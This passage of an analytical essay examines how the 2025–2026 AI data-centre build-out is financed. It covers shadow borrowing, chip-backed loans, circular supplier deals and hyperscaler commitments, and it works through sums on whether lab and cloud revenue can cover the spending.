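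The guarantee is about as large as the bonds, so the bondholders depend mostly on Meta's ability to pay. Yet Meta's own 20-year bonds paid 5.5% that month, about 1.1 percentage points less. On $27 billion, that difference is nearly $300 million a year at the start, which Meta pays through its rent. In return, Meta can walk away and reports less debt. The BIS calls arrangements like this "shadow borrowing".

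Meta has a similar project in Texas. The two projects will cost $41 billion, and Meta will put up a fifth of that, about $8 billion. Fitzgerald was unsure whether even this fifth will appear in Meta's reported capital expenditure.

Much of the money in such projects is private credit, meaning loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers and usually keep until repayment. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies, almost 8% of all their loans, and that the figure could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. The average interest margin on these loans was 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 on loans to other borrowers.

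They argued that this does not fit with the high share prices of AI companies. Lenders seem to consider AI companies about as risky as other borrowers, while shareholders expect exceptional profits, so one group may be wrong. The size of the loans weakens this comparison. AI loans in their data averaged $169 million, which suggests fairly small private companies, whereas the highest stock-market valuations belong to very large ones. Lenders also gain nothing from exceptional profits, so they can reasonably ignore them.

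### Loans secured on chips

In July 2025 CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. The interest rate was four percentage points above the standard short-term rate, or a little over 8% at the time, and the loan runs until August 2030. If CoreWeave stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and the income from the contract.

Chips lose value quickly, so loans used to buy them have to be paid down quickly. Suppose a neocloud borrows $7 billion to buy $10 billion of chips, which lose a quarter of their value every year. It repays an equal amount each year for five years.

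| Years after purchase | Loan still owed, $ billion | Normal value of the chips | Value if a glut halves prices | Lenders' shortfall in a glut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.60 | 7.50 | 3.75 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 4.20 | 5.63 | 2.81 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 4.22 | 2.11 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 3.16 | 1.58 | none |

Lenders are safe at normal prices, and in a glut they lose money only during the first three years of a loan. Much of the industry's debt is that young because companies did most of the borrowing in 2025 and 2026.

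Chipmakers sometimes reassure lenders by guaranteeing the future value of the chips, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). These guarantees help if one neocloud fails, but they help less in a general glut, because the chipmaker then has to pay on many of them at once while its own sales are falling.

Some lenders are already nervous. CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031, which are not backed by particular chips, recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, a yield of around 18%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. If safe bonds yield 5% and noteholders would recover 40% in a default, that price implies up to about a one-in-five chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, since investors also want extra return for bearing the risk. Faisal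 adds that Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly been trying to sell some of their AI loans. But borrowers with stronger backing can still raise large sums, and SpaceX arranged $32 billion of debt for chips in the same month.

### A circular deal, step by step

In circular financing, a supplier or cloud company funds a customer that commits to buy from it. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion.

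Suppose Nvidia and Microsoft invest the full amounts, and Microsoft spends $18 billion on Nvidia equipment and $5 billion on buildings and electricity to fulfil the contract. Both spending figures are invented for illustration. At a 75% profit margin, the equipment costs Nvidia $4.5 billion to supply. Anthropic receives $15 billion from the two suppliers and owes $30 billion, so it has to raise the other $15 billion from customers or other investors.

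| Cash gain or loss, $ billion | Anthropic pays the full 30 | Anthropic pays only the 15 it received |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −10 + 18 − 4.5 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Microsoft | −5 − 18 − 5 + 30 = 2 | −5 − 18 − 5 + 15 = −13 |

Both suppliers also own Anthropic shares, which would be worth much less in the right-hand column's scenario. Microsoft could recover some of its loss by renting the chips to someone else. Even so, the cloud company carries most of the risk in a deal like this, because it pays the chipmaker before it receives the lab's payments.

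This can be read more charitably as ordinary supplier finance, as when General Electric accepted shares from young power companies. Anthropic needed capital, and its suppliers knew its business better than most investors did. Investors that don't sell it computing, such as Singapore's state fund GIC, joined the same fundraising in early 2026. Nvidia's chips were also scarce, so it could have sold them to other customers for cash.

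A suspicious reader might conclude that the suppliers were funding their own sales. Money that Nvidia invests in a customer comes back as revenue, which raises Nvidia's profits and perhaps its share price, even though its own cash pays for part of the demand. Telecom equipment makers created sales in a similar way by lending to their customers, but Nvidia and Microsoft hold shares in Anthropic, so they cannot demand repayment as a lender could.

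A deal like this is suspicious if the customer could not pay without the supplier's money. When the companies signed, Anthropic's revenue run rate was around $9 billion a year, so suspicion was reasonable. By the end of October 2026 it was about $81 billion, while the minimum Anthropic has promised Microsoft averages $7 billion a year. The deal now looks like ordinary supplier finance that worked.

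Anthropic expects to incur half of its $900.9 billion in commitments by the end of 2030. That comes to more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its current revenue, so it needs further growth or more money from investors.

The Bank for International Settlements also worries about circular deals because their terms are "typically poorly disclosed" and the same asset may secure several debts, Fortune (2026) reports. Two lenders might each believe they have first claim on the same chips. Even if no asset is pledged twice, one lab's rent can support a neocloud's loan, a landlord's bonds and a chipmaker's forecast sales, so all three would weaken if the lab fell behind on its rent.

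### Commitments and the $4 trillion figure

At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and had another $152 billion in leases not yet begun and other obligations. Together these equal more than six years of its operating cash flow at the third-quarter rate. The purchases cover computing capacity, energy and the TPU systems that Alphabet plans to sell, so Alphabet already has customers for part of what it has committed to buy. Anthropic is one of the largest, and Alphabet is probably relying on Anthropic's commitments to meet some of its own obligations to suppliers.

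Off-balance-sheet commitments are binding promises to pay that companies do not record as debt. In November 2026 the Bank of England put hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, counting debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Faisal lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

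The Fed got a similar result for the seven companies it studied, finding more than $3 trillion of obligations beyond their recorded debt of around $800 billion. More than $2 trillion of those obligations are guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered.

None of this is a forecast of losses, because a company normally gets something for its money. An invented hyperscaler shows how far apart the two can be:

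| Promise | Amount counted, $ billion | Loss if everything it buys is worth half |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds that paid for existing equipment | 100 | 50 |
| 15-year lease at $10 billion a year | 150 | 52 |
| Chips on order | 80 | 40 |
| Residual value guarantee | 28 | 14 |
| Total | 358 | 156 |

The lease counts as $150 billion because the total is undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2040 counts the same as a dollar due tomorrow. At 5% interest, the rent is worth $104 billion today. The company would lose nothing if demand held up, but in a very bad case, where it had to sublet the building at half price, it would lose $52 billion, about a third of the undiscounted total.

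Adding up companies' commitments can also count one data centre twice. When Oracle leases a building from a developer and sells the capacity to Microsoft, both companies may have a commitment for the same computing. The total is still a useful measure of the spending companies could no longer avoid if they changed their minds, and it has grown faster than their debt.

### If a lab stopped paying

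If a lab that rented chips from both a hyperscaler and a neocloud failed after a year, the damage would depend on who owned which claims, because some investors lose their money before others.

The neocloud had bought $12 billion of chips with an $8.4 billion secured loan, $2 billion of unsecured notes and $1.6 billion from its shareholders. It has repaid a fifth of the loan. The lab's failure puts so many chips on the market that the neocloud's chips, which should be worth $9 billion, sell for $4.5 billion. A chipmaker had guaranteed them a value of $5.5 billion. The neocloud also rented its building from a developer, which had borrowed $2.4 billion of the building's $3 billion cost. Without a tenant, the building is worth $2 billion.

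| Who loses | Claim, $ billion | Loss, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | 8.0 of shares in the lab | 8.0, plus lost rent |
| Neocloud's shareholders | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| High-yield bond funds | 2.0 of unsecured notes | 2.0 |
| Private credit funds | 6.7 still owed on the chip loan | 1.2 |
| Chipmaker | Guarantee of 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Developer's shareholders | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Life insurers | 2.4 of bonds on the building | 0.4 |

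The hyperscaler loses the most money but can probably afford it. Bond funds lose everything they put into this investment, and insurers lose a sixth of what they put in. If a large technology company had guaranteed the rent, as Google did in Louisiana, it would cover the insurers' losses. The Fed warns that such companies may end up absorbing weaker companies' losses, so the large companies' accounts understate how much they could lose.

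Banks are also exposed indirectly, because many lend to private credit funds. If the funds in the example had borrowed half of the money for the chip loan, the funds' investors would absorb the whole $1.2 billion loss and the banks would be repaid in full. This is one reason the Fed can call the banking system sound while finding that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers, private credit and the utilities involved. That total includes ordinary loans to very strong companies. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, put banks' direct credit lines to private credit at about $220 billion, though commercial estimates reach $500 billion, according to Shaping Tomorrow.

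How fast the losses spread would depend on whether investors could withdraw their money. Most private credit funds lock it in for four to eight years, which prevents a run like the one on Jay Cooke's bank in 1873. Business development companies, American funds that lend to mid-sized businesses and often let savers withdraw, are more exposed to runs. Some were limiting withdrawals in autumn 2026, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the Fed's report. Funds short of cash stop making new loans, so even a healthy neocloud could fail if it needed to refinance.

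### The strength of the largest spenders

Defenders of the build-out are largely right that the companies doing most of the spending are profitable and have little debt. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta generated very roughly $650 billion in cash from operations over the past year, before equipment spending. The recorded debt of all seven companies on the Fed's list is only slightly more than that. By contrast, the American railroads of 1873 had borrowed most of the money used to build them.

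If the labs failed, these companies would also keep most of their income. Microsoft, for example, gets only a little over a tenth of its cloud revenue from the labs, though it would be left with the equipment it had bought to serve them. The hyperscalers can still slow their purchases of processors.

This defence applies poorly to Oracle, which has the lowest credit rating of the five. OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, several times Oracle's annual revenue. According to the BIS, the price of insuring hyperscalers' bonds against default rose most for the companies with lower ratings. The defence does not cover neoclouds or independent labs.

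The Fed noted that strong cash flows had kept hyperscalers' borrowing down "until this year". If spending reaches a trillion dollars in 2027, the companies' recorded debt will probably grow much faster than their profits.

### Central banks' warnings

In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues judged that the risks to the economy and to financial stability "appear moderate", noting that the boom was still smaller than the 1990s boom and that AI loans made up only about 5% of the average private credit fund's lending. But they warned that GDP growth had slowed by more than a percentage point on average after past investment booms, and that the slowdown was worst after the dot-com boom, even though that boom was relatively small.

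The Bank for International Settlements' own annual report in June warned much more sharply that disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing" and lead to a long investment bust. The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) compares the possible damage with the 2008 financial crisis. The report's own comparison is a little narrower, covering credit markets and a sudden repricing of risk from any cause, including higher interest rates.

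The two judgements are compatible. The January judgement was about how much harm a bust would probably do, while the June report described how bad it could get. Conditions had also changed by June, when the hyperscalers were borrowing far more than in 2025 and a war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices and interest rates.

In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and more likely to spread trouble from one market to another. The Bank also found that the British financial system had been resilient, and on the same day it proposed lowering the amount of capital banks must hold, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected an imminent crisis. In the Fed's autumn survey, 87% of 23 market contacts named AI as a leading risk, up from 50% of 20 in the spring, but samples this small are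 weak evidence of how likely a crisis is.

That month, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of value in a week before recovering some of it. Hedge funds that were cutting their borrowing made the recent swings larger, but the Bank of England found little effect on other markets. The week was only a partial test because no major AI borrower missed a payment, so it remained unclear where credit losses would fall. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, considers this uncertainty a danger in itself, because investors who cannot tell who holds the risk may sell everything connected with it.

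## Whether revenue can cover the spending

Shareholders and lenders will get their money back only if customers pay enough for what the new data centres produce. Optimists and sceptics mostly accept the same figures for spending and revenue but disagree about how long the equipment will keep earning money and how fast revenue can grow.

### Revenue needed for one year's investment

The owner of a data centre has to run it, replace the equipment as it wears out and give investors a return. A simple formula gives the revenue that covers all of this:

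yearly revenue needed = (depreciation + required return on the capital) ÷ (1 − running costs as a share of revenue)

The division allows for running costs. If they take 40 cents of every dollar, only 60 cents is left for depreciation and investors.

The four largest hyperscalers expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet put about 65% of its latest quarter's infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. The other 35% went into data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years. Suppose all four firms divide their spending this way, their buildings last 20 years, investors require a 10% return, and running costs take 40% of revenue.

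| Item | Calculation | $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Server depreciation | 474.5 ÷ 6 | 79 |
| Building depreciation | 255.5 ÷ 20 | 13 |
| Required return | 10% of 730 | 73 |
| Total | | 165 |
| Revenue needed | 165 ÷ 0.6 | 275 |

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, above all on the life of the servers:

| Change to the example | Revenue needed, $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| None | 275 |
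| Buildings last 10 years | 296 |
| Running costs take 50% of revenue | 330 |
| Investors require 15% | 336 |
| Servers last four years | 341 |
| Servers last three years | 407 |
| Three-year servers, 50% running costs and a 15% return | 561 |

The formula somewhat overstates the revenue needed because it charges the 10% return on the full $730 billion every year, even though part of that money is recovered through depreciation. With a level yearly payment, like a mortgage, the firms would need $232 billion of revenue a year if servers last six years and $368 billion if they last three. The formula also treats all the spending as new. The same four firms spent $150 billion in 2022, before the boom, and covering the $580 billion above that level would take about $218 billion of revenue a year.

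But these sums pay for only one year's investment. If the firms spent $730 billion every year, by the sixth year they would be running six batches of servers and would need about $1.65 trillion a year.

### Estimates of the revenue gap

The best-known attempt to measure the shortfall began in September 2023, when David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, asked in *AI's $200B Question* who would pay for all the chips Nvidia was selling. He put the missing revenue at $125 billion for each year of spending at the 2023 level. By June 2024, in Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question*, the total revenue needed had tripled.

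According to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, Cahn estimates the revenue needed to cover AI spending by doubling Nvidia's yearly revenue, because chips are about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubles it again because the companies that rent the computing also need a profit margin. In 2024, the revenue needed was about six times what AI companies were earning, a gap of more than $500 billion.

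Cahn's first estimate was revenue over the whole life of one year's chips. Comparing it with a single year's sales makes sense only after spending has been steady for several years. During a fast expansion, most of the chips' revenue is still to come, so the comparison makes the gap look larger than it is. The $730 billion already includes buildings, so the same method needs only the second doubling and gives $1.46 trillion. That is close to the $1.65 trillion for six years of steady spending, although Cahn's method adds the renting company's margin and leaves out investors' required return.

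The sceptics' case has changed since then. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, published on November 30, Cahn (2026) writes that the fundamentals of AI have never been stronger but that capital expenditure has reached "unsustainable levels". On this view, AI can succeed while many of the people who paid for the data centres lose money. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, makes a similar point about spending outrunning income. Cahn has an interest in this argument because start-ups of the kind he backs would benefit from a glut of cheap computing, but it has become harder to dismiss as spending has grown. Labs' revenue is rising very fast but would still have to rise many times over to reach $1.46 trillion.

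### How long servers last

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits. He argued that AI chips last only two or three years and estimated that the companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because the chips keep working that long.

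The companies disagree about how long servers will last. In January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its servers' assumed life to five and a half years.

Chips usually still work after three years, but their revenue depends on how long customers will pay to use them, and an owner may have good reason to replace a server that still works. Suppose a hypothetical data centre has enough power for only one batch of servers. The old servers bring in $50 million a year and cost $15 million to run, which leaves $35 million. A new batch would use the same power, bring in $140 million a year, cost $15 million a year to run, and cost $300 million to buy. Depreciation over six years and a 10% return on the purchase price come to $80 million a year, which leaves $45 million. The owner is therefore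 $10 million a year better off replacing the old servers, whatever their age.

A power shortage shortens a server's life because the owner can't run both batches of chips and retires the older one. When new chips are scarce, the owner keeps its old servers longer.

Electricity and AI chips are both scarce in 2026, according to partners at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz quoted in 董's *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”*. They expect new American data centres to need about 44 gigawatts by 2028, but the grid to add only about 25 by then. They also say that the price of AI chips, which normally only falls, fell and then recovered. That supports the companies' assumption that chips last six years, at least for chips already in service. The partners were announcing a fund that invests in AI infrastructure, so they have a reason to stress the shortage.

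Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, also expects the next generation of chips to make most existing data centres obsolete. A rack of servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts and now draws 100 to 150, which requires liquid cooling, higher voltages and stronger floors. If Horowitz is right, the buildings may not last 20 years either. But halving their life raises the revenue needed by only $21 billion, compared with $132 billion for halving the life of the servers, because buildings are a smaller part of the yearly cost.

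### The labs' revenue and losses

OpenAI's revenue reached about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and Nolan report that Anthropic had more revenue and a profit on the same kind of measure.

| $ billion | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 |
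|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.7 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Adjusted operating profit | −10.1 | −10.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Adjusted margin | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted figures exclude share-based pay, which came to $2.6 billion at OpenAI in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that pay included, the loss was about $13.5 billion. Neither loss figure measures how fast OpenAI is spending its investors' money, because an operating loss is different from the cash a company uses.

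OpenAI's losses are large but growing more slowly than its sales. Its adjusted costs rose about 24% between the two quarters, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while revenue rose almost 50%. If both rates held, OpenAI would break even in about a year. There is little reason to expect revenue to keep growing that fast, because its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September and about the same two months later.

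*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October run rate was $20 billion below the figure it had given investors a month before. The gap is due more to how the company counts partners' sales than to customers leaving.

Anthropic is the best evidence that a lab can grow quickly and cover its costs. According to Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. In the second quarter, it earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure.

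By the third quarter that had fallen to $1.72, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million before adjustments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company mainly blames $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, along with $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. If the same computing had cost half as much under long contracts, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion. So its margin suffered because it had too few computers for its customers, which is a better problem than having idle computers.

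A lab that cut development spending to show a profit would also lose much of its revenue within a year. *Anthropic's S-1 in charts* (Azhar, 2026) found that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. Some sceptics and optimists disagree over whether development costs are an investment or a running cost, but when models are replaced this quickly, they behave like a running cost.

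Before the share sale, PitchBook (2026) calculated that to be worth $965 billion, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40% to 50%. PitchBook put the margin at about 44% in the second quarter, already within that range. Reaching the required revenue from October's run rate of $81 billion would take growth of roughly 45% to 55% a year for four years. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, down from 144% in the second.

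### Price cuts

OpenAI's recovery came partly from "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Nolan reports that Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to lower prices and discounts between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than it would have grown without the cuts.

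A price cut lowers what a company keeps from each request by a larger percentage than it lowers the price. Suppose a company charges $1.00 for a request that costs $0.40 to answer, which leaves $0.60 for its equipment and investors. A 20% price cut leaves $0.40, so the company must answer 50% more requests to earn as much as before, and it may need to buy more servers to do so.

Lower running costs can make up for lower prices. Meta told investors that it expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which it says will make them profitable once their revenue is large enough. But a model that needs a tenth of the computing also needs a tenth of the chips, so some equipment will stand idle unless customers use the model about ten times as much. Data-centre owners therefore benefit from greater efficiency only if demand rises sharply, whereas labs benefit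 immediately.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

The labs have made long-term commitments to their suppliers but have few such commitments from their customers. Jeremy Kahn's *Fortune* article *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future sales. Anthropic's own commitments total about $900 billion, more than 80 times as much, though they stretch over many years.

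Anthropic's revenue is spread across many customers. More than 11,900 each spent at least $100,000 in the past year, and about 250 of those spent more than $10 million. Azhar considers customer concentration a minor issue. The company has begun to offer lower prices to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

The cloud companies depend more on a few customers. Their supporters point to order backlogs, the value of signed contracts that the companies have yet to fulfill. In January 2026 Microsoft reported a backlog of $625 billion, and OpenAI accounted for about 45% of it. Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud.

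The value of a backlog depends on whether the customers can pay. If Anthropic's revenue fell, it would still be legally obliged to pay, but it might not have the money. A hyperscaler's contracts with thousands of ordinary businesses are stronger evidence of lasting demand than one large contract with a lab, even if the lab's contract has a higher stated value.

### Counting the same dollar twice

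Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100 to use Claude, and Anthropic pays Amazon $58 for the computing. Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and Amazon reports $58. Adding them gives $158 of AI revenue, but the law firm paid only $100.

The same double counting happens on a large scale. In the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $27 billion. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, and OpenAI would have spent another $12.5 billion if it spread its budget of about $50 billion evenly over the year. Adding this spending to the labs' revenue gives about $49 billion, although customers paid only $27 billion.

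The two labs record sales through partners differently, which adds to the confusion about their revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned investors not to compare Anthropic's run rate directly with the revenue that most software companies report.

Double counting can also hide where the money comes from. By the figures above, OpenAI's computing costs more than its customers pay it, so investors must cover at least $2.5 billion of its computing bill in an average quarter, before it pays any staff. The cloud company receives the same amount whether the money comes from customers or investors, but investors will not keep providing it forever. Start-ups that rent computing may also rely on investors' money, since private AI companies raised $225.8 billion in 2025, by a count that Longterm Wiki cites.

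Two sound methods avoid the problem. To judge whether data centres cover their costs, analysts can use cloud revenue, allowing for the part of it that investors fund. To judge whether AI as a whole covers its costs, they would count only what final customers spend and compare it with the cost of the data centres plus the labs' staff, data and other expenses.

### Cloud growth and shortages

Chittum reports that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rose 48% in the third quarter of 2026 and that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled. The whole cloud market grew 55% over the past year, an increase of about $60 billion a quarter, or $240 billion a year.

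The increase is larger than last year's investment requires. The five largest hyperscalers spent about $413 billion in calendar 2025, and xAI and the neoclouds spent about $41 billion. If servers last six years and the example's other assumptions hold, this spending requires about $170 billion of revenue a year. Some of that revenue should come from outside the cloud market, since Meta earns its money from advertising.

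Higher spending by Anthropic and OpenAI accounts for a little over a quarter of the $60 billion increase. Anthropic spent about $8 billion more on computing in the third quarter than in an average quarter of 2025, and OpenAI's tripled budget implies a similar rise. Even if investors had paid for all of the labs' share, the remaining $44 billion a quarter, or $176 billion a year, would still cover what the 2025 investment requires.

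This year's spending will be much harder to cover. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, spent $51.1 billion in the third quarter, according to Fitzgerald. A full year of spending at that rate would require about $77 billion of extra revenue. AWS has a quarter of the cloud market, or about $175 billion in revenue a year, and Amazon believes AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40% would add $70 billion in the first year, which is nearly enough, but growth of 20% would add only $35 billion. AWS needs less than $77 billion of extra revenue because some of the spending replaces old servers that already have customers, but it still needs most of the growth Amazon predicts.

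Supporters of the spending also point out that companies cannot build fast enough to meet demand. Microsoft says that demand still exceeds its supply. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz contrasts AI chips with the unused fibre of the telecom boom, because buyers reserve nearly every chip before it is made. He describes auctions for thousands of chips that lasted days, and resellers charging four times the original price. Suppliers of key parts have sold their output up to 2028.

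Shortages can exaggerate demand. A customer who expects to receive half of what it orders may order twice as much, or order from two suppliers and cancel one. Cisco, the biggest maker of internet equipment, had to write off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001 after such orders disappeared. Today's long contracts make cancelling harder, and the orders for chips already running at full capacity were real, but orders for 2028 are weaker evidence of demand.

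AI can also take revenue away from the companies that pay for it. Google's search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter, down from 17% in the second, and some investors fear that people are using chatbots instead of search. If AI caused the whole slowdown, it cost Alphabet about $2.8 billion in the quarter. Based on Synergy's market shares, Google Cloud's revenue was about $27 billion, up more than $13 billion from a year earlier, so the gain is still several times the loss. The comparison would be much worse if search revenue began to shrink.

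### The record of revenue forecasts

Most forecasters expected the labs to earn less than they have. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from 2025 with what happened. The comparison included superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress.

| Forecast | Run rate expected | Outcome |
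|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027*, largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Todd, frontier AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic at about $131 billion in the autumn |

Todd says revenue is the one area where his forecast may be too high. The forecast covers slightly more than the two labs, but their revenue would have to grow by more than half in a few weeks to come near it.

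Sceptics' forecasts of decline have been inaccurate. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu checked the forecasts of Zitron, a widely read critic of the industry. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026.

Luu's figures also give some support to a narrower doubt. Meta's operating profit grew by only 10% in that half-year, so its profit margin fell from about 42% to 36%. Depreciation on the new data centres will keep rising for years after the money is spent, so Meta will need fast revenue growth just to keep its profits level.

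Forecasters underestimated the spending as well. Alphabet now expects to spend about two thirds more in 2026 than analysts predicted at the start of the year, while the two labs' $131 billion in revenue is less than 50% above what superforecasters predicted. The comparison is loose because the forecasters and periods differ, but it suggests that revenue can beat every forecast while the money needed to cover the spending grows faster.

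### What customers gain

Customers will keep paying only if AI is worth more to them than it costs, and the newest evidence on this is their spending. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, according to Rijo, which means that businesses that were already customers a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. Since most of them could leave at short notice, they must think they are getting something for their money.

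But spending can grow faster than results, because some companies are experimenting and others fear falling behind competitors. A few very large increases could also account for much of the 900%, since the figure reflects all customers' combined spending rather than a typical customer's.

Direct measurements of savings are older and show smaller gains. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 and found that chatbots saved their users about 3% of working time on average. Those users did not have today's agents, which write software or do research for hours on their own, so the figure is probably much too low for 2026. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than forecasters had expected, but sees no large effect yet on GDP or employment.

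The clearest large gain comes from within the AI industry. METR's finding that Anthropic develops AI about twice as fast as it did a year ago suggests that agents are worth a great deal to software and research companies, but it provides little evidence of their value to hospitals, shops or factories.

A rough calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose an office worker costs an employer $80,000 a year, and the employer is willing to pay half of what AI saves. If AI saves 3% of the worker's time, the employer will pay $1,200 a year, and producing $275 billion takes about 230 million such workers, more than the whole United States has. If AI saves 20%, the employer will pay $8,000, and about 34 million workers are enough. Covering the spending looks very unlikely at 3%, but quite possible at 20% with customers in several rich countries. The calculation leaves out what companies might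 pay for AI to do work that employees would never have done, such as testing thousands of drug candidates.

### The assumptions that decide the matter

The dispute can be treated as a question of how fast cloud revenue must grow to pay for the extra investment, assuming it has to do so by the autumn of 2028. The five largest hyperscalers spent about $413 billion in 2025 and are expected to spend about $795 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. Subtracting $155 billion a year for ordinary business, the 2022 level, leaves $1,833 billion of extra investment over the three years. Cloud revenue was running at about $434 billion a year in the autumn of 2025 and is now running at $672 billion.

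| Life of servers | Extra yearly revenue needed, $ billion | Cloud revenue needed by autumn 2028, $ billion | Growth needed in each of the next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 690 | 1,124 | 29% |
| Four years | 856 | 1,289 | 39% |

Cloud revenue grew by 55% in the past year, so growth could slow considerably without leaving the companies short. That is a better position than claims of a $600 billion shortfall suggest. The calculation has two errors that work in opposite directions. Meta has to pay for its share of the spending from advertising, which lowers the amount that cloud revenue must cover. But cloud revenue would have grown even without AI, and some of that growth has to pay for ordinary spending that the calculation leaves out.

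The assumed server life changes the revenue growth needed by about ten percentage points a year. The best evidence on server life will be the rents that companies can charge for chips bought in 2023 and 2024, which will soon be old enough to show whether Burry or Nvidia was closer to the truth. Lower prices could matter as much. If they raised running costs from 40% to 50% of revenue, the six-year case would need about 37% annual growth instead of 29%.

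Investors' willingness to keep funding labs' losses is harder to quantify. If they stopped, cloud companies would immediately lose some rent, but the larger risk is to the long-term contracts in their backlogs. Anthropic could probably keep paying cloud companies at its current size, but OpenAI would need deep cuts to do so.

The revenue needed also increases if spending keeps rising. A further $1,090 billion in 2028 would need about $350 billion more revenue a year, on top of the amounts in the table. Companies that can cover each year's investment from the next year's growth are safe only while the growth lasts, and they cannot know in advance which year's investment the following year's growth will fail to cover.

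## How investor expectations set the pace of development

Customers do not yet pay for everything that AI companies build, so the pace of building depends partly on what investors expect customers to pay later. Companies see changes in those expectations in their share prices and the interest rates on their debt.

### The expectations loop

When investors expect large profits from AI, they pay more for shares in AI companies and accept a lower yearly return on the money they supply. Hyperscalers and labs can then raise money cheaply and spend it on computing power, which researchers use to develop better models that attract customers. If revenue beats the forecasts, investors become more optimistic and raising money becomes even cheaper. If revenue disappoints, investors become less optimistic, raising money becomes more expensive, and companies spend less on computing power, which slows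 development.

A standard formula for the price of a share shows how much small changes in opinion matter:

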